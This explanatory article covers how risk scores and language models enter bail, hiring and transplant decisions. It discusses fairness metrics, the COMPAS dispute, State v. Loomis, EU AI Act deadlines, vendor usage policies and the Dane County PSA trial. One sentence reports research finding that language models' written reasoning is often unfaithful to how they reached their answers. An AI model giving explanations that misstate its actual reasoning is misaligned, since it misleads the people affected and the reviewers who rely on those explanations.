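# Making AI decisions in criminal justice, hiring and medicine meet human moral expectations

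## What people expect of these decisions and how the software makes them

Courts, employers and hospitals use software to help decide which defendants go home before trial, which applicants get an interview and which patients get priority. Some of these programs are formulas short enough to work out on paper. Others are large language models ("language models" for short), AI systems trained on text that answer written instructions. People want these decisions to be correct and also to meet moral standards, most of which are much older than computers. Much work in law, medicine and computer science now aims to make software meet those standards.

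Three ordinary cases show where software enters these decisions. Police have arrested a man for theft, and a judge has a few minutes to decide whether he waits for trial at home or in jail. The file includes a score for his risk of being arrested again. A woman applies for an office job along with four hundred others, and a program ranks the applications before a recruiter opens any of them. A patient with kidney failure has been on the transplant list for two years, and when a donor kidney becomes available, a formula ranks the candidates.

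These three people would probably expect much the same things. They would want the decision to be accurate and to treat people equally, so that a second applicant with the same record and a different skin colour gets the same rank. They would want it to be based on relevant reasons, such as medical need rather than the patient's neighbourhood. They would hope that somebody had considered them individually and not only the category they fall into. If the answer was no, they would want an explanation and a person who is accountable for the result.

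A moral expectation is what a person affected by a decision is owed, according to the public, the law or a profession. Software cannot use an expectation in that form, so someone has to replace it with a specification, which is a rule, number or instruction that represents it in the system.

People's expectations of these decisions often conflict, which makes them harder to meet. A postcode may improve a prediction of new arrests, but most people would still call it a bad reason to jail someone. People also expect attention to the individual, which is hard for any statistical method to give because it treats a person like others with similar recorded characteristics. The sectors also differ in whether everyone can get the outcome they want. A judge can in principle release every defendant, but a surgeon with one kidney and ten patients who need it can treat only one of them, whatever formula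 is used.

### A survey on how AI should reason

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied whether people care how an AI system reaches its answer when the answers are equally good. They surveyed 150 people in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Participants read descriptions of three imaginary kinds of AI. "Process-Hidden AI" cannot give an accurate account of how it reached its output. "Machine-Reasoning AI" gives an accurate account, but its reasoning can feel foreign to human ways of thinking. "Human-Reasoning AI" also gives an accurate account, and its designers meant it to mirror "how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem". The researchers told participants to assume that all three were equally accurate, then asked which they would rather rely on for each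 of 16 tasks, from rewriting an email to choosing the target of a missile.

A statistically significant majority chose the human-reasoning kind in 5 of the 16 domains, including bail eligibility, the allocation of scarce medical resources, moral advice and military targeting. Participants leaned towards machine reasoning for fixing software errors, weighing investment risk and flagging card fraud, and towards the kind that explains nothing for weather forecasts and meeting schedules.

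Screening job applications was also on the list, but Keswani and colleagues do not name it among the five. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. The bail question, about "your eligibility for parole or bail", put respondents in the position of the person being judged, while the hiring question, about applicants for "a position at your company", put them in the position of the employer. Job seekers might well answer differently, and a few participants did mention hiring when the researchers asked an open question about where they would want human-like reasoning.

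A second part of the survey covered kidney allocation and self-driving cars in more detail. Most participants called accuracy essential. Over a quarter also considered it essential that an AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter found this very desirable. More than half also rated truthful explanations, understandable explanations, correction of biases and the ability to adjust the system's reasoning as essential or very desirable.

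The paper argues that AI developers should build systems that reason like their users, but one set of its own figures is slightly at odds with this. Participants rated, from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would raise their trust in an AI in low-stakes and high-stakes uses. With higher stakes, the rating for a clear explanation rose by 0.80 points and the rating for correcting errors and biases by 0.76. The rating for deciding as the respondent would want rose by 0.37, the smallest increase of the five. People seem to want human-like reasoning when a lot is at stake, but they want to understand the decision and have its biases corrected at least as much.

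The sample was small and narrow. The researchers dropped eight participants who finished unusually fast or slowly. Three quarters of the group were white, only a tenth were 30 or younger, and 60% had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants answered as members of the public and did not need to have appeared before a judge or waited for an organ. The descriptions also favoured one side, since few people would choose "foreign" over "thoughtful, informed". Keswani and colleagues call the study a pilot and ask for surveys in other countries. It is reasonable evidence that many Americans care about the reasoning behind bail and transplant decisions as well as the result, but it offers little evidence about how strongly they care or what anyone else thinks.

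### From data to decision

Most court and hospital systems that predate language models produce a risk score, a number that ranks people by the predicted chance of an outcome, such as a new arrest. Developers start with data, such as the records of several thousand past defendants. They pick a target, the recorded outcome that the system will predict. Then they look for the formula that best predicts the target from what the court knew at the time.

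A common choice is logistic regression. It adds up the facts of a case, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the sum z into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose only earlier arrests count and the best fit is z = −1.5 + 0.4 × (number of earlier arrests). A defendant with no earlier arrests gets a predicted chance of 18%, one with three gets 43%, and one with five gets 62%. Real formulas have more inputs, and their developers often round the weights to whole points so that a clerk can add them up.

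To turn a probability into a decision, somebody must set a threshold, the score at which the decision changes, for example from release to detention. With a threshold of 50% in the invented formula, the fourth earlier arrest changes the recommendation. The data don't determine where the threshold should be. That depends on how bad it is to jail a man who would have stayed out of trouble, compared with releasing one who would not, and this is a moral judgment even when an engineer makes it. The last step is usually human review, in which a judge, recruiter or doctor sees the score and may depart from it.

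The target that the software predicts deserves scrutiny because it is rarely what people care about. A court wants to prevent crime, but its records contain arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who breaks the law. An arrest is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody has measured. Inputs can also be proxies, whether or not anyone intends it. Spending on a patient can stand in for illness, and a career gap can stand in for a disability that the employer never asked about.

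The records are also incomplete. Courts learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if they release him, and employers learn how well an applicant works only if they hire her. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. A developer who trains a formula only on released defendants has to guess how the detained ones would have behaved, and the guess is least reliable for the kinds of defendants judges have nearly always detained.

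### Counting the errors

The usual measures of whether a score works, and whether it works equally well for everyone, come from one small table. For example, a court might score 100 people, release all of them, and wait to see what happens.

| | Arrested again | Not arrested again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

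The base rate is the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs, here 30 of 100, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged, here 16 of 70, or about 23%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who are not flagged, here 6 of 30, or 20%. Each error rate is calculated from the counts in one column.

A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. The rows of the table show that 60% of the flagged people and 10% of the others were arrested again. If both figures hold for men and women separately, the score is calibrated between the sexes, and a "high risk" label means the same chance of rearrest for a man as for a woman.

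Judges and defendants care about different numbers. A judge deciding about a flagged person wants to know how often flagged people are arrested again, which is 24 of 40. A defendant who would have caused no trouble cares that 16 of the 70 people like him were flagged, because he might be one of them. Moving the threshold does not satisfy both, since a higher threshold flags fewer harmless people but misses more of the others. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot be calibrated for each group and also have equal error rates across them. This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a score used in US courts.

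### Cases put into words

A language model handles a case differently. A recruiter might paste in a job description and several CVs with the instruction "rank these applicants by their qualifications", or a nurse might paste in a note on a patient and ask for a recommendation. The model returns a ranking or recommendation as text, often with reasons. Nobody has picked a target for this decision, there is no fixed list of inputs, and there may be no visible threshold. The instruction serves as the specification, together with what the model learned in training about how such cases usually go.

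A formula has no column for an applicant who left work to nurse a parent, but a language model can take in a sentence about it, so it seems better placed to consider the individual. It also supplies an explanation in plain words, though that explanation may not be the true one. Keswani and colleagues cite research by Barez and others, who found that the step-by-step reasoning language models write out is "frequently unfaithful" to the computation that produced the answer. Anyone can check that only earlier arrests moved the score in the invented bail formula above, but a reader can't check in the same way whether an applicant's "strong communication skills" were the real reason for a language model's decision.

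Researchers mostly test language models by examining their outputs. In a paired test, they submit two cases that are identical except for one personal trait, such as a name that suggests another race, and compare the decisions. The cases are often vignettes, short written scenarios that psychologists have long used to study how people decide. This method is cheap and isolates the effect of the trait. But a vignette contains only the details its author thought to include, and a model that treats two short vignettes alike may still err on a real forty-page file.

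### Who writes the expectations down

Most of these expectations were written into constitutions, codes of medical ethics and anti-discrimination laws long before the software existed. One example is the US legal concept of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In Mobley v. Workday, a US court is now considering how employment law applies to screening software. Rules that specifically address AI are newer, and the broadest is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers criminal justice, hiring and medicine.

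The Act bans a few practices outright. Since February 2025, for example, it has forbidden using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. "High-risk" systems are legal but carry duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, a system can be classed as high-risk because it is part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or because it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

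| Sector | High-risk uses, in short | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Assessing the risk that a person offends or reoffends, for law enforcement; helping judges to interpret facts and apply the law | 2 December 2027 |
| Hiring | Filtering applications, evaluating candidates | 2 December 2027 |
| Medicine, listed uses | Triage of emergency patients; deciding eligibility for public healthcare services | 2 December 2027 |
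| Medicine, products | AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment | 2 August 2028 |

The duties match fairly closely what the three people at the start would want. Providers must manage risks, check their data for bias and design the system so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop it. Organisations that use a listed system must assign oversight to someone with the competence and authority to do it, and must tell people that the system plays a part in decisions about them. Another article gives people harmed by such a decision a right to an explanation of the system's role.

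None of the high-risk duties is in force yet. They were to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products, but that summer the EU's legislators postponed them to the dates in the table, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Their stated reasons were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies to supervise and assess the systems. According to the European Parliament's note, the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The right to an explanation is in a chapter that the legislators did not postpone, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those are among the postponed parts, so its legal force before December 2027 is unclear.

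Two gaps will remain after these dates. A system already on the market when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private employer could keep using an old, unchanged screening program indefinitely. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people, so the Act may never cover some of the points formulas used in courts and hospitals.

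In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines, with examples, on how much a program must contribute to a decision before it counts as high-risk. Angene (2026) interprets them for employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* and points out that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a hiring decision, even when a human makes the final one. Having a manager sign off does not by itself exempt a company from the duties.

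AI developers also set rules in the terms their customers accept. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, customers may not automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including employment, medicine and law enforcement, without human review. They also may not predict whether someone will commit an offence "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling", which is close to the wording of the EU ban. Any law enforcement use needs the company's approval first.

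Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is stricter about criminal justice. The version that took effect on 12 November 2026 bars customers from using the company's models to "make or suggest decisions" in this area, including decisions about detention, sentencing and early release. This rules out the bail case even with a judge in charge, although courts may use the models for legal research. The policy allows use in hiring and medicine if a qualified person meaningfully reviews each recommendation and has the authority to change it, and if the person whom the decision concerns learns that AI was involved. These conditions apply to screening and ranking job candidates and to setting priority on a waiting list. OpenAI's policy does not define a reviewer in comparable terms or include a general duty to tell the person concerned.

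Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that entirely favour the individual, such as granting eligibility for a healthcare programme. This is sensible, since few people demand a hearing when a decision favours them. The same reasoning would not apply to the transplant list, where moving one patient up moves another down. Anthropic does not mention waiting lists in the exception.

OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners, and Anthropic can agree on different restrictions with government customers. Both policies are contract terms, so either company can cut off a customer it finds in breach, but a rejected applicant has no obvious way to invoke them. Neither policy covers statistical formulas or other developers' models.

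### Where an expectation can get lost

The EU's duties and the companies' terms both rely heavily on the human reviewer at the end. Researchers have tested how much reviewers actually correct, using judges and the Public Safety Assessment, a US pretrial score. But something people expect of a decision can be lost well before a reviewer sees the case.

Equal treatment can be lost when someone chooses the software's goal. An employer who asks for applicants resembling the people who did well at the firm before has made a moral choice, perhaps without noticing. If the firm promoted mostly men, that choice puts equal treatment at risk before a developer writes any code. A reviewer will struggle to see this later, because the program does exactly what the employer asked and the scores look sound.

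A system with a defensible goal can still fail to meet people's expectations because of how developers build it. They may have few records of some group of patients, or know outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released. They may choose a threshold because it flags a convenient number of cases. With a language model, the equivalent step is a sentence or two of instructions, which somebody may have written quickly and never tested on a pair of matching cases.

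Decisions can also fail to meet people's expectations because of how the software is used. Judges may follow a score for some defendants and override it for others. A hospital may decide who deserves a bed using a score that predicts who will need expensive care. Often people lack the time to review every case. If a recruiter opens only the top twenty of four hundred applications, the program has in effect rejected the other 380 on its own.

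## COMPAS: a risk score that is fair by one measure and unfair by another

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk score that courts, jails and probation offices use in many parts of the United States. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. Judges later began to see the scores when setting bail or sentencing.

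Staff fill in a questionnaire using the defendant's criminal file and an interview. COMPAS draws on 137 questions about criminal history, social environment, personality and attitudes, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a draft study of a New Mexico jail. The software combines the answers into 43 scales, some of which predict behaviour and others identify needs such as drug treatment. It then converts each raw result into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference population. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

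The scale for violent reoffending has five inputs: history of violence, history of noncompliance, problems with work or education, current age, and age at first arrest. Race is not one of them. Northpointe has published which inputs each scale uses but keeps their weights secret.

### The dispute of 2016

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation that concluded COMPAS was biased against black defendants. The investigation used data from Broward County, Florida, where most people answer the questionnaire when they are booked into jail and judges use the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

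A companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept those from the pretrial stage, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated any score of 5 or more as a flag. The figures for black and white defendants were as follows.

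| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Among people who were arrested again, it had given a low score to nearly half of the white defendants and just over a quarter of the black ones.

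Northpointe replied that these were the wrong measures, and that a given score should mean the same thing for everyone. The last row of the table shows that it roughly did. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the same data and found COMPAS approximately calibrated by race. If anything, black defendants had slightly more new arrests than white defendants in the same risk category, so on this measure the scores did not overstate black defendants' risk.

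Raising the threshold from 5, which critics also thought was too low, widened the gap in relative terms. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, the false positive rates were 16% for black defendants and 5% for white ones. The exact percentages are less certain than they look because the data have flaws. ProPublica estimated that about 4% of its matches between scores and court records were wrong, and Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important mistake in how ProPublica had put together the two-year samples.

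Another of ProPublica's claims is weaker. Its reporters fitted a statistical model and concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, an attempt to reconstruct parts of the secret formula, disputes this. Its analysis suggests that COMPAS scores depend non-linearly on age and, after allowing for this, do not necessarily depend on race. The error rates in the table come from simple counts, so they do not depend on ProPublica's model.

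### Why both sides were right

Chouldechova explained the conflict with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no flag in any group:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate, and p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, with reoffending measured here by new arrests.

The identity comes from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN(1−FNR) of them. A fraction PPV of all flags are correct, so there are pN(1−FNR)/PPV flags in total. The remaining fraction, 1−PPV, are wrong flags on people who do not reoffend. Dividing the number of wrong flags by (1−p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

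Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of all flags, so there are 500 flags, 200 of them wrong. The false positive rate is 200 out of the 500 people who don't reoffend, or 40%. In the group with a base rate of 0.4, 400 people reoffend and the score flags 240 of them. That makes 400 flags, 160 of them wrong, and a false positive rate of 160 out of 600, or about 27%. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders, but people who don't reoffend are much more likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate.

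Because recidivism rates in Broward County were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, COMPAS could not have had both equal predictive values and equal error rates for the two groups. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the white level, while keeping positive predictive values equal, would require their false negative rate to rise from 28% to around 70%.

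Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem at about the same time, for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. No score can meet all three unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the prediction is perfect.

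The proof starts from calibration, which makes a group's average score equal its base rate p. Let x be the average score of those who reoffend and y the average of those who do not, and assume both are the same in each group. Then p = px + (1−p)y in each group. If the groups have different base rates, both equations hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

COMPAS is far from that exception. When ProPublica compared pairs of defendants, the risk category ranked them correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a later review of the debate by one of the researchers who proved the theorem, points out that the result also applies to human decision makers. Removing the software would not remove the conflict as long as judges still based their decisions on predicted risk.

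### Ways to impose a fairness measure

One way to seek equal error rates is to remove from the data any information that reveals a defendant's race, including indirect signs such as a postcode. This makes predictions less accurate, because some of that information also predicts new arrests. The review cites a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no single cleaned version of a dataset can guarantee equal treatment in every later use.

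Developers can also constrain the training, either by selecting the most accurate formula among those with similar error rates across groups or by penalising formulas in proportion to the gap in error rates. They can then plot how much accuracy they lose with each reduction in the gap, which at least lets someone choose deliberately. When base rates are unequal and prediction is imperfect, fully equalising error rates still means giving up calibration. Even where two measures are compatible, Pleiss and colleagues found that achieving both meant making predictions worse for one group without improving them for anyone else.

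A court can set a different threshold for each group without changing the score. This lets it accept unequal predictive values, which Chouldechova thinks may be the best approach in some cases. She finds that even small differences in predictive value allow a wide range of error rates. But a flag would then mean different things for the two groups. Her identity implies that black defendants in Broward County would have the same error rates as white defendants only if about 70% of those flagged were arrested again, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. A black defendant and a white defendant with the same score could also get different decisions because of their race. Many people would consider that a violation of equal treatment, and the review notes that there is legal pressure against it as well.

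Some researchers have proposed software that decides only some cases and passes the rest to a person. If the software picks cases in which the groups have equal base rates, it can satisfy every fairness measure on those cases. But the theorem still applies to the whole process, including the cases the person decides.

### Which measure should count

The main argument for equal error rates is the harm of wrongful detention. Chouldechova imagines a rule that gives every flagged defendant the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average penalties would then differ by the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the penalties were 30 days in jail and none, the Broward rates would mean an average of 13.5 days for black defendants who would not reoffend and 7 days for their white counterparts.

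More serious criminal records do not fully explain this gap. Chouldechova found that it persisted among defendants with few earlier offences and among those charged only with misdemeanours. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of being wrongly flagged as high risk were 1.72 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that calibration concerns what we should believe about a person, while fairness concerns what we do to them. She prefers the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it reflects how a decision maker weighs the two mistakes. In Broward County, COMPAS produced about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants and about 0.76 among white defendants. Hellman thinks such a difference may be a sign that the court is more willing to jail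 harmless people from one group than from the other.

Corbett-Davies and Goel object that a group's error rates depend on its members' mix of risk levels as well as on how the court treats them. Suppose everyone has either a 20% or a 60% chance of reoffending, the score identifies these chances correctly, and the court detains only the people at 60%. Group A has 50 people at each risk level. Sixty of its members would not reoffend, and the court detains 20 of those, a false positive rate of 33%. Group B has 80 people at 20% and 20 at 60%. Seventy-two would not reoffend, and the court detains 8 of those, or 11%. The rates differ even though the court applies the same rule to everyone and judges everyone's risk correctly.

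Error rates can also improve without helping anyone in detention. If police began booking another hundred low-risk people from group A for trivial offences, group A's false positive rate would fall from 33% to 14%. So unequal error rates do not prove that a score is biased. They still matter, because harmless members of group A are three times as likely to be detained as harmless members of group B.

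The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only one of these measures that bears on fairness, since even the best possible predictions can produce unequal error rates. But calibration alone is a low standard. A score that gave every black defendant in Broward County 51% and every white defendant 39% would be perfectly calibrated. A court that detained everyone who scored above 50% would then detain every black defendant and release every white one.

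All of these measures rely on arrest records, which are an imperfect record of crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people ProPublica counted as not reoffending probably did reoffend. This matters most if police catch one group more often than another. If half of black reoffenders and a third of white reoffenders were arrested again, a score that correctly gave a 30% chance of arrest would mean a 60% chance of reoffending for a black defendant and 90% for a white one. The score would be calibrated for arrests but much harsher on black defendants than on white ones when judged by reoffending, which is what a court cares about. Nobody can tell from the Broward data how far this happened. A US care programme had a similar problem when it used cost to measure illness.

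The objection weakens Northpointe's defence more than ProPublica's complaint, because "the same score means the same risk" is true only of the risk of arrest. But the objection does not make ProPublica's error rates accurate. Blum and Stangl have shown that, under some assumptions about how the data became biased, requiring equal error rates can make decisions more accurate. Applying that result to a particular county would require evidence that those assumptions hold there.

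Judges need a score that means the same thing for each defendant, or they can't interpret it, but that doesn't determine how they should respond to a high score. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that courts should treat high risk as a sign that someone needs support, not as a form of blame. Unequal error rates matter a great deal when a high score leads to jail. They would matter much less if it led to help with housing or drug treatment, needs that COMPAS was partly built to identify. Bernard Harcourt goes further and argues that punishment should depend only on what people have done, which would rule out using risk scores to decide it.

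### The same score for women and men

For women and men in Broward County, the pattern is reversed. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Downey reanalysed ProPublica's data and found false positive rates of about 32% for both sexes and false negative rates of 39% for women and 37% for men. But 51% of flagged women faced a new charge within two years, compared with 64% of flagged men. Women received scores one or two points higher than men with the same actual risk.

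This is fair by ProPublica's standard but unfair to women by Northpointe's. Anyone who argues in the dispute about race that equal error rates are enough has to accept that a court may detain women who pose less risk than the men it releases. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Downey calculated that giving both sexes the predictive values of defendants as a whole would require a threshold of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. False positive rates would then be 39% for men and 9% for women. Of those who went on to face a new charge, 74% of the women would fall below their threshold, compared with 31% of the men. Unlike in the racial case, the correction would favour the group with the lower base rate, in this case women.

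### What State v. Loomis allowed

Seven weeks after "Machine Bias" appeared, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) on whether judges may use COMPAS at sentencing. Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report the judge received before sentencing included Loomis's scores on three COMPAS scales, all of them high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to a total of six years of confinement and five of supervision.

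Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process for three reasons: he could not check the secret formula, the score described a group rather than him, and it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments but limited how judges may use the scores.

On secrecy, the court said that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers attached to his report, such as his number of earlier arrests, and could argue that the score was wrong. This check can expose a false entry, but not a bad weight or a calculation error. *The Age of Secrecy* suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. Loomis's expert witness also testified that the trial court did not know which state's population the software had compared him with.

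The court took the argument about individual treatment more seriously. Northpointe's own guide says that risk assessment predicts the behaviour of groups. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision can score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The court accepted that letting such a score determine a sentence would raise due process problems, but it allowed judges to consider the score alongside other information.

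The court held that taking sex into account makes the predictions more accurate. The state said that COMPAS compares each offender with a reference group of the same sex. This alone probably doesn't make men's and women's scores comparable, because a woman who ranks high among women may still be less likely to reoffend than a man who ranks equally high among men.

Under the ruling, judges may consider a COMPAS score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to set. They may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determining factor in the decision about community supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and warn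 the judge that:

- the developer has kept the weights and the calculation secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk;
- the comparison uses a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and the tool needs constant monitoring;
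- COMPAS was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings call for caution, but a judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" about race does not learn which way the errors run, how large they are or how to adjust for them. The limits are also hard to apply because, for the defendant, diverting him from prison and deciding whether to send him there are the same decision. The requirement for independent reasons did not help Loomis, because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted that he had given it little or no weight. Nobody can check such a statement in a single case, but researchers have tested, with a score other than COMPAS, whether judges decide differently when they see the score.

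### COMPAS in 2025 and 2026

COMPAS is still in use. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections reported in fiscal year 2025 that it uses the tool from intake onwards to assess the risk of reoffending, and that the results influence which programmes people enter and how the department supervises them. Severson describes it as one of the most widely adopted tools of its kind, used in hundreds of jurisdictions.

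The jail in Severson's study, in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, uses COMPAS to assign people to minimum, medium or maximum security. Across 40,170 bookings between 2021 and 2024, the share with at least one recorded rule violation was 10% at minimum security, 17% at medium and 27% at maximum. The levels only weakly distinguished people who broke the rules from those who did not, scoring 0.585 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grouping the scores into only three levels probably lowers that figure, which does not directly measure how well COMPAS predicts reoffending after release.

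Staff overrode the recommended level in about 5% of cases. Severson takes this as a sign that they apply the tool consistently, but it could equally mean that they rarely question it. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with the score about 10% of the time.

Severson also found that women at medium security broke the rules more often than men at the same level, after allowing for time in jail. But in Broward County, women were less likely to be arrested again than men with the same scores. A tool can therefore overstate women's risk of rearrest in one place and understate their risk of breaking jail rules in another, so a county can't rely on a fairness check done elsewhere. The New Mexico study compares results by age and sex but not by race.

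## The Public Safety Assessment: a trial of judges with and without a risk score

People generally expect a person, not a score, to decide whether a defendant goes to jail. One reason is responsibility. Imai (2025), a Harvard statistician who helped run the trial described below, said in the talk *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that we may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable". Another reason is protection, since a judge who sees the whole case should notice when a score is wrong about a defendant and overrule it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in Loomis when it let judges see COMPAS scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence.

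The best evidence on whether judges correct a risk score's mistakes comes from two randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges soon after an arrest.

### Nine factors and a recommendation

The PSA uses nine factors. Eight concern criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates, and the ninth is age. It does not use race or sex. The developers appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression and rounded them to whole numbers. Unlike Northpointe, they publish how the scoring works. The foundation Arnold Ventures paid for the PSA's development and helped fund both trials.

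Each defendant gets three scores: the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each rated from 1 to 6, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation. The scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own framework, which reflects its resources and how much risk it will tolerate, so the moral choice of a threshold is made locally. The judge may accept the recommendation, change it or ignore it.

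In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendation is either a signature bond (release on a signed promise to return to court) or cash bail (release only after paying a deposit). "Release" here means a signature bond, although some defendants given cash bail pay it and go free, and some given a signature bond stay in jail because another authority, such as the immigration service, wants them held.

### The Dane County trial

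Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only for even-numbered cases. Only the clerk knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. In both groups, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

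Defendants did not know whether the judge had the printout. If a judge had told a defendant that a formula rated him dangerous, he might have behaved differently after release, and the researchers could not have separated that effect from the effect of the judge's decision.

The main results are in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), a paper with the same title as Imai's talk. The results cover 1,891 people and include only each person's first case.

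| Recommendation and decision | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 510 | 543 |
| Release recommended, judge set cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail recommended, judge released | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail recommended, judge set cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions matching the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the formula's recommendation more often with the printout, by 5.6 percentage points. That is more than chance would easily explain, so the judge paid some attention to it. But the share of defendants given cash bail stayed at about 25%, because the changes offset each other. When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the formula recommended release, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout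 and 11% with it.

Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the printout made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men with high scores. This would widen an existing gap between the sexes. They found little effect on racial differences.

### Measuring errors that nobody can observe

The researchers had to count two kinds of mistake to find out whether the decisions improved: releasing someone who is then arrested again, and setting cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again if released. Because of selective labels, court records show only the first kind, but the trial's design partly solves this problem.

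In the first published counts, the judge released 494 people in the group without the PSA who were not arrested again (52.4% of the group), compared with 503 in the group with it (53.1%). Because the case number assigned people to groups at random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge either released each of these people or gave them needless bail, so if the share correctly released was 0.7 points higher with the PSA, the share given needless bail must have been 0.7 points lower. This difference is known even though the amount of needless bail in each group is not.

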